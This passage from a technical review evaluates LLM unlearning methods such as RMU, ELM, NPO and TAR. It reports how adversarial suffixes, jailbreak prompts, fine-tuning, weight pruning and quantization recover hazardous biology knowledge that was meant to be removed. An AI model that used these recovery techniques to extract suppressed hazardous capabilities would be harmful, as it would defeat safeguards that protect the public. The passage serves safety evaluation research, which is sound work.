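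They also compared eight methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The table shows logit accuracy on the plain biology questions and on the best of ten altered versions. It also shows scores on tinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge. RMU+LAT adds adversarial training on the hidden states to RMU, and PB&J stands for "PullBack & proJect".

| Method | tinyMMLU | Biology, plain | Biology, best altered prompt |
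|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 58.1% | 32.5% | 54.7% |
| PB&J | 61.2% | 32.3% | 35.2% |
| Representation rerouting | 58.5% | 32.4% | 32.7% |
| RMU | 53.3% | 27.3% | 29.9% |
| RMU+LAT | 50.1% | 30.0% | 31.7% |
| TAR | 49.6% | 27.1% | 31.0% |
| Gradient difference | 45.6% | 27.4% | 28.8% |
| Representation noising | 37.2% | 25.3% | 26.8% |

Accuracy rose by more than four points only with ELM, and picking the best of ten prompts would produce some rise by chance. Jang and colleagues say that RMU and TAR remove knowledge more robustly, but that the models with low tinyMMLU scores, including TAR's, may have resisted the prompts partly because they had lost general ability. TinyMMLU has only 100 questions, so a five-point gap between two methods is weak evidence of a real difference, but representation noising clearly did a lot of damage to general ability.

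RMU does not seem to remove the knowledge, since subtracting the noise it adds restores most of the lost biology accuracy. Rewording a question leaves that noise in place.

ELM is also the only one of the eight with a loss designed to keep text about the forgotten subject fluent. But it differs from the others in other ways too, such as training small adapters in a few early layers, so although the comparison shows that ELM hid knowledge, it can't show that fluency was the reason.

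### ELM and optimised suffixes

Gandikota and colleagues had reported that ELM was highly resistant to attack. They used the kind of automated search that Li and colleagues had run against RMU, which looks for a 20-token suffix that makes the model likely to begin a compliant answer. The search succeeded against the original models within 200 steps. After more than 5,000 steps, the ELM models still gave off-topic responses, one of which was an advertisement for an essay-writing service. A second, faster search method also failed.

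Both results can be true because the two tests require different things of the model. Gandikota and colleagues left out the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write about the hazardous topic at length, and ELM's fluency loss trains it to change the subject in that situation. A multiple-choice question requires only a letter, and a model can rank four letters correctly even if it is very unlikely to start a paragraph on virology.

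The search also covered a small part of what a user could type. It tried only short strings after the question, so it would not have found a long passage in another language placed before the question. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only knowledge in English, and that a model could retain harmful knowledge that their measures don't detect.

The search's failure against ELM is weak evidence that the knowledge was removed, because the search also failed against RMU, and a simple edit can restore the RMU model's knowledge. In the examples that Gandikota and colleagues print, the attacked RMU model wrote disconnected fragments, and a model trained with representation noising repeated a sentence about deprecated messages.

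Suffixes have worked against some unlearning methods that don't use a fluent target. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) reports that a stronger version of the search substantially weakened NPO's unlearning on WMDP. The NPO model's predictions for the first few tokens of a reply had stayed close to the original model's, which probably gave the search an easy starting point. Training the model to withstand small changes in its weights prevented the recovery. NPO therefore hid knowledge here, even though its loss doesn't reward fluent text.

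### ReLearn's resistance

The best evidence for a fluent method comes from ReLearn, which trains a model to give vague but relevant answers. Xu and colleagues compared it with gradient ascent and NPO, both with a retain loss, on questions about invented people's private details. One test used a jailbreak, a role-play prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions. The other converted the weights from float16 to bfloat16, a number format that rounds them more coarsely. This changes the weights rather than the prompt, but it is a useful check because it may undo unlearning that moved the weights only very slightly.

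The scores are the share of answers that count as forgotten.

| Method | Jailbreak: before → after | Rounding: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1.00 → 0.95 | 0.93 → 0.84 |
| NPO | 0.99 → 0.90 | 0.88 → 0.72 |
| ReLearn | 0.87 → 0.93 | 0.72 → 0.73 |

ReLearn was the only method whose score didn't fall, but it started with the lowest score, and gradient ascent still scored higher after both tests. So ReLearn's score changed less, but the table doesn't show that it leaked less knowledge.

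The starting scores may show an effect of prompt format that Xu and colleagues don't discuss. Their printed examples use direct questions for the jailbreak and unfinished sentences for the rounding test. If all the test items followed this pattern, asking the model to complete a sentence instead of answer a question lowered ReLearn's score from 0.87 to 0.72, a larger drop than the jailbreak caused in any model. Some of the drop could come from how the scoring handles short completions.

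The score also doesn't measure removal, since a vague answer counts as forgotten even if the model still stores the details. ReLearn's score even rose under the jailbreak, even though a prompt can't remove anything from a model's weights. The role-play presumably just led the model to write an answer further from the stored one.

The printed replies from the other two models are more informative. Before the jailbreak, both models answered a question about how to contact an author by repeating the word "at". Afterwards, the NPO model gave her correct email address and the gradient-ascent model gave part of it. When Xu and colleagues rounded the weights, the gradient-ascent model went from repeating "at" to giving another invented person's correct street address. These are single examples, but a model can't guess an invented street address, so the facts were still in the models when they produced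 gibberish.

### Correcting the model

Users often tell a chatbot that it is wrong, or ask it to think again. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether this brings back knowledge of hazardous biology after unlearning with gradient ascent, NPO or RMU. None of these methods has a fluent target.

In one test, they asked the model to reconsider without saying whether its answer was right. In another, when the model answered wrongly, they told it so and made it choose from the three remaining options, where random guessing would be right 33% of the time. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

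| Method | First answer | After reconsidering | Second choice, if the first was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66.9% | 65.5% | 48.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 25.0% | 41.5% | 67.5% |
| NPO | 24.9% | 47.8% | 60.3% |
| RMU | 26.9% | 26.8% | 36.8% |

The gradient-ascent model's first answers seemed to show no knowledge, but its second choices were right twice as often as guessing would be. They were also right more often than the original model's second choices, but only because the original model had already answered the easy questions correctly, so its second choices were on the harder ones. On Zephyr-7B, asking the model to reconsider helped much less, but second choices were again right about 60% of the time after gradient ascent and NPO.

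These models had probably learned to favour one letter regardless of the question. That would put the accuracy of their first answers at 25%, and removing that letter would reveal a sensible ranking of the others. Their MMLU scores support this explanation. Gradient ascent had lowered Llama's score from 57.4% to 24.8%, so the model had apparently stopped answering multiple-choice questions properly on any subject. An evaluator who looked only at the first answers on biology would have reported near-perfect unlearning.

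RMU did better, with second answers close to chance accuracy. But the RMU version of Llama changed only 18% of its wrong answers when told they were wrong, compared with 99% for NPO. Pan and Wang call this "behavioral rigidity" and don't take it as a sign of deeper forgetting. When they raised the learning rate for gradient ascent and NPO, those models' second answers also became less accurate, but the models stopped responding to corrections too.

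They also put five other questions, with feedback on each answer, before the one they scored. This raised biology accuracy by up to about ten points after gradient ascent or NPO, in some cases even when the earlier questions were about sociology. MMLU scores also rose, so part of the gain probably came from a damaged model getting better at the format.

### How a babbling model can pass

In these tests, changing the prompt recovered knowledge after both fluent and less fluent unlearning methods. Among the fluent methods, ELM clearly hid knowledge. ReLearn withstood one jailbreak, but that test couldn't have detected knowledge hidden behind a vague reply. Changing the prompt also recovered knowledge after unlearning with LLMU, gradient ascent and NPO, which often leave a model writing gibberish.

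Prompt tests are also biased against fluent models. A model fails such a test only if it gives the answer it was supposed to forget. To get that answer from a fluent model, the prompt only has to get past whatever hides the knowledge, but with a babbling model it also has to make the output coherent.

Suppose that half of 100 fluent models and half of 100 that produce gibberish contain hidden knowledge. If altered prompts recover it from 30 of the fluent models but only 5 of the others, hidden knowledge will seem six times as common in the fluent group, even though it is equally common in both.

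Asking the model questions it should still be able to answer, using the same altered prompt, can show whether the prompt has impaired it more generally. Pan and Wang's data include such a check. After a conversation containing five biology questions, the RMU version of Llama scored 24.7% on hazardous biology, slightly below its 27.2% without the conversation. Pan and Wang describe this as stronger forgetting. But in the same conversations, its score on MMLU, which covers subjects such as history and law, fell from 55.2% to 23.0%. A model this impaired would score about 25% on biology by guessing, whether or not it had forgotten any biology.

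## Recovering knowledge by small changes to the weights

Fine-tuning can recover knowledge that no prompt brings out, because a few training steps can repair both a model's ability to write and its access to stored knowledge. But the same training can also teach the model the answers from scratch.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, report a case where part of the recovery was probably new learning. They used NPO to make Yi-6B, a model with about six billion weights, forget a collection of paper abstracts and computer code, which lowered its accuracy on the collection from 78.9% to about 51%. Fine-tuning on the same collection then raised accuracy to 82.7%, higher than before unlearning. They suggest that unlearning had reorganised the model's knowledge in a helpful way, but a simpler explanation is that they trained the model on the text they tested it with.

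The better relearning tests therefore keep the answers to the test questions out of the training data.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger divide the forgotten facts into five parts of 157 each. They fine-tune the unlearned model on four of the parts (628 facts) and test it on the fifth. The facts have to be independent, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the rest. For example, the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain gives no clue to the year Pac-Man came out. If unlearning only taught the model to withhold such facts in general, training it to give some of them should make it more likely to give the others.

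They applied this test to Llama-3-8B and three kinds of knowledge from its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, groups of subjects from MMLU, and the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. Many WMDP questions overlap, so they kept only 785 of the 3,260. They used plain sentences to make the model unlearn the facts, but fine-tuned and tested it with four-choice questions, because a fact that has been removed should be missing in every format.

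Two of the unlearning methods, gradient difference and RMU, do not train the model to produce fluent text in place of the forgotten material. The third, "random incorrect answer", rewrites each wrong option as a plain sentence and trains the model on these fluent but false statements. The strength of each method was set so that accuracy on retained material fell by no more than 5%.

Their measure of recovery is

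recovery rate = (unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning) / (original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning).

For knowledge from the original training, the rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. If the original model scored 70%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 61.6%, and the model would have 81% of its original advantage over guessing. Most of the knowledge was still there, so all three methods had mainly hidden the facts, although training on wrong answers had initially lowered accuracy less than the other two.

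Stronger unlearning made little difference. When Deeb and Roger left out the retain loss, fine-tuning still often brought the facts back. In one series of tests on the event years, they strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25%, no better than guessing. The model had lost its general ability to answer multiple-choice questions, yet its accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after fine-tuning.

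### Facts added by fine-tuning

The results were different for invented facts. Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years, fine-tuned the model on them, and then applied the same three methods. The recovery rate was again high after RMU, but below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes to a model, which later training can easily reverse.

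A second experiment makes it unlikely that their test just can't detect facts that came from fine-tuning. They trained only the first half of a model's layers on a set of birthdays, until the model got 98% of them right. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the birthdays must still have been in the first half. Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the others. Fine-tuning quickly brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back up to 83%, so the test can detect facts of this kind when they are still in the weights.

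The test could still miss facts that are hidden separately in different parts of a model. Deeb and Roger also tried only one set of invented facts, and the result was sensitive to errors in that set. In an earlier version, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and fine-tuning did recover the information.

If facts added by fine-tuning are easier to remove, a method may look better on TOFU than it would on knowledge from a model's original training. This caveat applies to the depth scores from Lee and colleagues, where two methods with fluent targets, UNDIAL and AltPO, came first. Their success in removing facts about invented authors doesn't show whether they could remove a model's knowledge of virology.

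### Recovery from ten passages

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, fine-tuned each of three unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on ten examples from the retain set, which by design doesn't contain the hazardous material. The versions were the public RMU model, one that they trained with NPO and a retain loss, and one that they trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions. Only the DPO version has a fluent target. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions, where the original model scored 64.4%.

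| Method | After unlearning | After ten examples | Share of lost accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| DPO with refusals | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |

Ten passages can't contain the answers to 1,273 questions, so most of this knowledge must have been in the weights. General repair of a damaged model doesn't explain the gains either, because MMLU scores changed by less than two points. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models recovered fully. Doshi and Stickland's models had also regained roughly their original accuracy after training on ordinary web text.

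Ranking the methods by how easy they were to reverse doesn't give the same order as ranking them by fluency. RMU, which often produces gibberish, was the easiest to reverse, followed by refusal training and then NPO.

Łucki and colleagues found that the three models ranked in the same order when they deleted weights. They removed weights that mattered for text on hazardous subjects but not for general questions. Removing 0.9% of the weights raised the RMU model's accuracy to 54.0%, removing 2.4% raised the DPO model's to 50.4%, and removing 2.0% raised the NPO model's to 40.4%. Deleting weights can hardly teach a model biology, so a small part of each network must have been suppressing the knowledge.

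### Loosely related text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested whether someone could reverse unlearning with public information. They took 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on related topics, and had a language model use the articles to write general paragraphs that answered none of the test questions. They fine-tuned unlearned versions of Zephyr-7B on these paragraphs, then asked the models 70 WMDP questions without the answer options. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning lowered the average to 1.67 with gradient ascent, 1.09 with gradient difference and 1 with NPO, and fine-tuning raised all three to between 5.0 and 5.2.

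These models were trained to forget using low-rank adapters, and Hu and colleagues found that this kind of unlearning is easier to reverse than unlearning that changes all the weights. The grades are also ambiguous, because a model that goes from gibberish to relevant sentences will score higher even if its facts are wrong. Fine-tuning a retain model in the same way would have shown how many points came from fluency alone.

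A Harry Potter experiment gives clearer evidence because it tests for an exact name. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on the books and on discussions of them, then applied the unlearning method from *Who's Harry Potter?*, which trains the model on generic continuations. Asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then fine-tuned it on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger", and the model answered "Hermione Granger". After light unlearning, this recovered the name more than 70% of the time, but heavier unlearning made recovery harder. So training on fluent replacement text had hidden the name, and the model could recover it from passages that didn't contain it.

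To see why this happens, they had Llama-2-7B memorise lists of first names containing the pair "Anthony Mark". They unlearned the lists until the model no longer produced the pair, then fine-tuned it on the same lists cut off just after "Anthony". This raised the probability of "Mark" after "Anthony", although the new training data did not contain "Mark". After 17 steps, the model produced the pair every time if the lists had contained it seven times each, 23% of the time if three times, and never if once. Unlearning had made each name less likely but had not removed the link between them.

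In this experiment, relearning on English text ending in "Anthony" brought back the pair every time, compared with 20% of the time for a list of women's names and 9% for gibberish. Hu and colleagues concluded that relearning works better when the text is related to what the model forgot.

### Sentences of the same form

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that the form of the sentences in the training text matters more for recovering knowledge than their subject. On an earlier benchmark, BLUR, closely related text had recovered the most knowledge. But some of the related texts were longer, so the models trained on them for more steps. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every text and took each model's best score during training, most of the difference disappeared. For Harry Potter, meaningless "lorem ipsum" filler worked about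 as well as descriptions of the characters.

They then separated form from subject with TOFU. They made Llama-2-7B-chat forget ten authors and tested whether it could give an author's full name from a date and place of birth. One relearning set contained other questions about the same authors. The second asked for full names in the same way as the test, but for authors whom the model was supposed to remember. To measure similarity of form, they used

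similarity = 1 − (number of character edits needed to turn one text into the other) / (length of the longer text).

The name questions about other authors scored 0.45 on this measure and the other questions about the same authors scored 0.23.

The model recovered far more on the name questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, fine-tuning on the same authors brought back no names, while fine-tuning on different authors brought them back within a few updates. This is surprising because the data on the same authors can contain the answers. In one printed example, the question is where an author was born, and both the question and the reply include his full name. The data on different authors contains none of the forgotten names, so the model must have kept them.

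The forgotten answers all begin in much the same way, with something like "The full name of the author is". Yoon and colleagues found that unlearning lowered the probability of this shared opening more than the probability of the names. When they supplied the opening, the gradient-ascent model gave the right name about 90% of the time. The model had mainly lost the ability to start the sentence, and training on similar sentences restored it. Rewording the forget-set questions before unlearning prevented much of the recovery, which supports this explanation.

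The same thing can happen with hazardous subjects. In a small test with WMDP, Yoon and colleagues took sentences from a biochemistry review that a model had unlearned through gradient ascent, and replaced the important terms with irrelevant words such as "kayaks" and "viaducts". After they fine-tuned the model on the resulting nonsense, it answered five questions about the review almost as well as it had before unlearning.

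Yoon and colleagues also compared fluent and less fluent methods. Models trained to refuse, through either plain refusal training or DPO, stopped giving the names sooner than models trained with gradient ascent or NPO. But when the researchers fine-tuned all the models on name questions about other authors, the refusing models recovered almost completely within a few steps, while the others consistently recovered less.

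This supports the claim that fluent methods hide more, at least where the fluent target is a refusal. But damage to the model may account for some of the difference. A separate check on a model unlearned with the original questions found that its answers about retained authors had a word overlap of only 0.10 out of 1 with the right answers. A model this damaged may take longer to recover a name because it takes longer to recover anything. The result also differs from that of Łucki and colleagues, whose refusing model was harder to reverse than the RMU model but easier than the NPO model.

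### Forgetting that fine-tuning can't reverse

Relearning can fail completely if unlearning damages the model enough. Xu and colleagues classify unlearned models by whether their other abilities collapsed and whether fine-tuning restores the forgotten material. They applied 100 unlearning requests in sequence to Yi-6B, using gradient ascent with different learning rates (the size of each training step), and then fine-tuned each resulting model on the whole forget set. They also measured how far unlearning had moved the hidden states, averaged over the layers.

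| Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | After relearning | Movement of hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 133.2 |

Before relearning, accuracy on the retain set fell to 14.4%, 6.2% and 0.0% in the three cases. After relearning, it returned to about 65%, its original level, at the two lower rates but not at the highest. The models' poor answers before relearning would therefore not have been enough, on their own, to tell which of them could recover.

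Unlike a retain model, the model trained at the highest rate couldn't learn these abstracts and programs from the forget set, even when trained on the answers. Its weights make the knowledge no easier to recover, which meets the definition of removal, but only because the model can no longer learn much of anything.

Easier tests can also recover almost nothing from a collapsed model. Xu and colleagues tried reworded prompts, a jailbreak, five worked examples and 4-bit rounding of the weights on a gradient-ascent model with 0% forget-set accuracy, and none of them raised its accuracy above 0.03%. Fine-tuning on the forget set raised it to 78.2%. In a further comparison, the same amount of retain-set text raised it to 75.9% and unrelated text to 65.7%. Unrelated text can't teach a model the contents of particular abstracts, but it may restore a general ability to predict academic prose. Without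 a retain model, we can't tell how much of the 65.7% depends on having seen these abstracts before.

The study also includes UNDIAL and AltPO, which have fluent targets, as well as RMU and PDU. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. These results are for the highest learning rate, again with relearning on the forget set.

| Method | Forget set after unlearning | Forget set after relearning | Retain set after relearning | Movement of hidden states |
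|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | 7.9% | 61.3% | 60.2% | 24.7 |
| AltPO | 4.8% | 52.4% | 58.7% | 31.8 |
| RMU | 2.3% | 45.5% | 56.8% | 40.3 |
| PDU | 1.6% | 41.2% | 54.9% | 45.7 |

The two methods with fluent targets recovered the most, as the claim about fluency predicts. But recovery also falls steadily as the hidden states move further, and the models that recovered less on the forget set also recovered less on the retain set. So the fluent methods may have been easier to reverse only because they changed the model less. At the two lower learning rates, all four methods recovered to at least 72%.

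Xu and colleagues came closest to lasting forgetting without collapse by combining gradient difference with WAGLE, which changes only the weights that most affect the forgotten material. In one run, forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated text raised it to only 31.5%. But retain-set accuracy also fell seriously, from 65.5% to 51.4%. They used only milder relearning data in this test, whereas a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance in their main experiments. They call the WAGLE result only "seemingly irreversible".

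### Rounding the weights

Quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, involves no training data, so it can't teach the model anything. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that it can undo unlearning. They used gradient ascent and NPO to make models forget BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books. They ran each method alone and with a term to protect retained knowledge, which was either ordinary training on the retain set or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions on that set. They then rounded the weights to 4 bits.

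The scores below show how closely the models' continuations matched the text of the Harry Potter books, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Full precision | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 85.3 |
| Retain model | 14.3 | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 0.0 | 17.9 |
| Gradient ascent + drift penalty | 13.0 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 7.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 0.4 | 66.0 |
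| NPO + drift penalty | 12.4 | 70.9 |

Three of the four protected models started at roughly the retain model's level or below and rose to at least 66. The fourth, the gradient ascent model, stayed at zero, but it also scored zero on questions about retained material, so it was probably too damaged to answer anything.

Zhang and colleagues report that, on average, the protected methods left 21% of the forgotten knowledge at full precision and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. Averaging the published scores for both collections gives similar figures, about 23% and 86%, but the two have different baselines. The 4-bit figure compares each rounded model with the original model rounded the same way, and rounding had made the original less accurate. Compared with the original at full precision, the rounded models kept about 62%.

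Neither percentage is strictly a share of knowledge, because a model without the knowledge still scores above zero. On questions about the news articles, the rounded retain model scored 36.0 and the rounded original 54.4, so by this measure a model that had never seen the articles would "retain" 66% of them. A more informative measure is how far each unlearned model's score lies from the retain model's towards the original's. On these questions, the four protected models were between 77% and 96% of the way to the original after rounding, so the main finding still holds when a retain model is the baseline.

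The explanation is that unlearning moves the weights very little. Quantization to N bits replaces a weight w with

Q(w) = Δ·round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w|/2^(N−1).

If the largest weight in a group is 200, the rounded values are 25 apart with 4 bits and about 1.6 apart with 8 bits. Suppose unlearning changes a weight by 0.5. The rounded value changes only if the weight crosses the boundary between two values. If the weights are evenly spread, this happens about 2% of the time with 4 bits and 32% of the time with 8. At 4 bits, nearly all the weights therefore round to what they would have been without unlearning. Consistent with this, rounding to 8 bits recovered very little knowledge.

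Unlearning usually makes such small changes because developers want the model to stay useful. Zhang and colleagues note that common unlearning benchmarks use learning rates of 0.00001 or less, while the original training of Llama-3-8B peaked at 0.0003. When they raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the network most involved in the forgotten text, the rounded model unlearned using NPO with retain training scored 0.0 on the Harry Potter text, down from 66.0.

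None of these methods trains the model toward a fluent target, so the study is not direct evidence about refusals or false answers. But its results fit the idea that small changes to the weights preserve both a model's fluency and its knowledge.

### When the test teaches the model

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many recovery tests add information to the model they are testing. They turned TOFU into 2,000 four-choice questions and fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Its accuracy on the remaining questions rose significantly. Phi-1.5 had not been trained on TOFU's invented authors, so it had no knowledge of them to recover. The questions must share patterns that help with the answers, perhaps because GPT-4 tends to give invented writers from a certain country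 a certain kind of name or subject.

Feng and colleagues make a similar argument about optimised prompts. Łucki and colleagues had raised the RMU model's biology accuracy to 53.9% by putting a 100-token string in front of each question. A string of that length from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can carry about 100 × log₂(32,000) ≈ 1,500 bits. Feng and colleagues estimate that the right answers to 55% of about 1,300 four-choice questions take 1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits, so the string could in principle contain those answers.

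It is hard to see how the string could have contained the answers, because Łucki and colleagues used only six questions to find it, and the search had no access to the other answers. When Feng and colleagues tried to show that a string can carry answers, they first trained a model on the whole WMDP biology test and used that model to search for the string. The string then raised the accuracy of a version that had not been trained on the test from 39.9% to 53.8%. This is a good reason to distrust strings found using a model trained on the answers, but not strings found using only six questions.

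Another objection is that the results depend on how the answers are scored. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning restored much more WMDP accuracy when they compared the probabilities of the letters A to D than when they compared the probabilities of the full answers, especially after NPO. Hu and colleagues had seen something similar with RMU, which they could reverse for multiple-choice questions but not for sentence completions. The scoring method matters more for predicting what a user could get the model to write than for deciding whether knowledge is still in the weights. Recovery on one measure is enough to show that the knowledge is still there, provided that the recovery doesn't come from patterns in the questions.

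Feng and colleagues misquote one result, saying that five examples from the retain set raised the RMU model to 62.4%. Those five examples came from the forget set, which makes the result less surprising. Ten examples from the retain set gave 61.6%, so the broader point that little data is needed still holds.

### The same training for a retain model

Held-out facts and unrelated data make it less likely that a test teaches the answers, but the experiment with Phi-1.5 shows that held-out questions aren't always enough. The direct solution is to give a retain model the same fine-tuning and measure how much it gains. Phi-1.5 served as a retain model for TOFU in that experiment, but there was no unlearned model to compare it with.

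In an invented example, researchers test models on four-choice questions about forgotten facts after fine-tuning each model on the same 100 questions about other facts.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 80% |
| Retain model | 30% | 40% |
| Unlearned model A | 30% | 70% |
| Unlearned model B | 30% | 42% |
| Unlearned model C | 25% | 26% |

Without the retain model, A seems to have regained 40 of the 50 points it lost, or 80%, and B seems to have regained 12 points, or 24%. But the retain model gained 10 points with nothing to recover, so the fine-tuning itself must be worth about that much. The knowledge left in the weights is better estimated as

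(unlearned − retain) / (original − retain),

with all three scores taken after fine-tuning. For A this gives (70 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 75%, and for B it gives (42 − 40)/(80 − 40) = 5%. A was hiding most of its knowledge, while B had lost nearly all of it and learned a little from the test.

C scores −35%, which can't be a share of knowledge. It gained almost nothing from training that helped the retain model, so it is either damaged or built to resist fine-tuning. To check this, the researchers could teach C and the retain model facts that neither has seen. If C also learns those more slowly, its low score is weak evidence of how much it has forgotten.

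None of the WMDP results above include this control, because a retain model would be too expensive to train. They rely instead on the argument that ten harmless passages, or the deletion of a few weights, can't supply so many answers. That argument is strong when the recovery is nearly complete, as it was for RMU, and weaker when a model regains only a few points.

Deeb and Roger could run the control for their invented birthdays. A Llama-3-8B model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% after the same fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient difference and after training on wrong answers, so even if the original model had a perfect score, these two unlearned models got fewer than 35% of the questions right, which is close to the control's score. RMU's high recovery rate means that it had mostly hidden the birthdays. Training on wrong answers, which has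 a fluent target, therefore passed this test, and so did gradient difference, which has none. RMU also has no fluent target, and it failed.

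## Fluent and degenerate methods under the same tests

Recovery results from separate studies are hard to compare because each team chose its own models, forget sets and training settings. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on eight unlearning methods. For each method, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,600 passages from the WMDP biology forget set, with up to 1,600 Wikipedia passages as the retain set. They saved eight versions per method during training and added a public TAR model, for a total of 65 models.

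They then tried to recover the biology knowledge with 11 attacks. Five change only the prompt. The other six, which they call "model tampering", change the model itself. Two of the six disturb its internal numbers, one deletes 15% of its weights, and three fine-tune it on biology papers or Wikipedia text. Che and colleagues say the fine-tuning takes at most 16 steps and 128 examples, but their list of settings includes some runs with 400 examples and up to 50 steps.

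For each method, they report the version with the best "unlearning score":

score = (drop in biology accuracy − drop in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − 0.25).

A score of 1 means the model does no better than chance on the WMDP biology questions and has lost no general ability. MT-Bench, the test of general conversation, counts for half of the general ability measure, and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and AGIEval, count for a quarter each. The table gives the MT-Bench score out of 1 and accuracy on the biology questions.

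| Method | MT-Bench | After unlearning | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.78 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.78 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| ELM | 0.76 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation rerouting | 0.76 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Representation noising | 0.71 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU+LAT | 0.71 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.68 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
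| Gradient difference | 0.13 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.12 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Seven of the eight models regained at least 70% of the accuracy they had lost, and ELM regained all of it. The models can't have learned most of these answers from the fine-tuning data, because for six of the methods, a single training step on 64 passages from the biology retain set raised accuracy by more than 25 points.

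If fluent models hid more, the methods with high MT-Bench scores should also have high accuracy after tampering. Che and colleagues don't report this relationship, but the Spearman rank correlation calculated from their table is about 0.39, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. With only eight methods, the correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the usual 5% level. It also depends heavily on the two damaged models, falling to about 0.08 when TAR is excluded and rising to about 0.49 when gradient difference is excluded too.

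Fluency would not have helped anyone guess which models had hidden their knowledge, either. Someone who guessed that all eight had hidden it would have been right about seven. Guessing that only the fluent models had hidden it would have been right about those six, and about TAR if it had lost the knowledge, which also makes seven at most. That guess would have been wrong about gradient difference, which could barely write a sentence but went from 25% to 67%.

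Che and colleagues discount TAR's resistance because the model was so badly damaged, but the damage that MMLU and AGIEval measure can't fully explain it. TAR scored 54% on MMLU and 31% on AGIEval, and gradient difference scored almost the same, 52% and 32%, yet TAR regained 8 points and gradient difference regained 42. A more likely explanation is that TAR simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. In this version, each simulated attack lasted 16 steps, about as long as many of the real ones. The TAR model may have lost the knowledge, or its weights may only be hard to repair with brief fine-tuning.

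### General fluency and fluency in the forget domain

MT-Bench barely covers hazardous biology, so a high score doesn't show that a model writes well about it. RMU's score of 0.68 is close to the original model's, but Fan and colleagues quote an RMU model's reply to a virology question that reads "it is not the way it is added by someone". Representation rerouting ties with ELM at 0.76, but Che and colleagues describe another model trained with it as designed to answer harmful requests with random-seeming text. Several of the six models at the top of the table may well produce incoherent text about the subject they were trained to unlearn. A fair test of the claim would measure these models' reverse perplexity on WMDP prompts, which the study doesn't include.

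Sorting the methods by training objective gives a different result. ELM, the only one of the eight with a fluency term, recovered the most after tampering. It also gained the most from altered prompts, as it did in the 2025 prompt study. But ELM had a one-in-eight chance of coming first by luck alone, and it was only four points ahead of gradient difference.

Fan and colleagues applied 12 unlearning methods, including more with fluent targets, to the same base model, then retrained each resulting model on the forget set for 100 steps. The models trained with gradient difference, NPO or SimNPO generally resisted relearning better than those trained with ELM or with DPO toward refusals, as the correlational reading predicts. But they also resisted it better than models trained with RMU or representation rerouting, neither of which has a fluent target.

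The order could change when the fine-tuning data was unrelated to biology. After 250 steps on school maths, film reviews or sentence comparison, NPO was less robust than RMU on multiple-choice questions. Among the fluent methods, ELM had almost no resistance to jailbreak prompts, while IDK+AP, which trains directly on refusals, barely changed. Fan and colleagues suggest that gradient difference and NPO resist jailbreaks partly because these models have become bad at generating text, which limits what a prompt can elicit.

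The two studies disagree about gradient difference. Che and colleagues recovered almost all of the knowledge it had been used to unlearn, but Fan and colleagues found it among the methods more resistant to relearning. Both used the same base model and benchmark, so the difference presumably comes from the training settings or from how they ran the relearning. Because a method's rank can change this much between studies, a single study's ranking is weak evidence about what fluent output indicates.

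### Relearning after collapse

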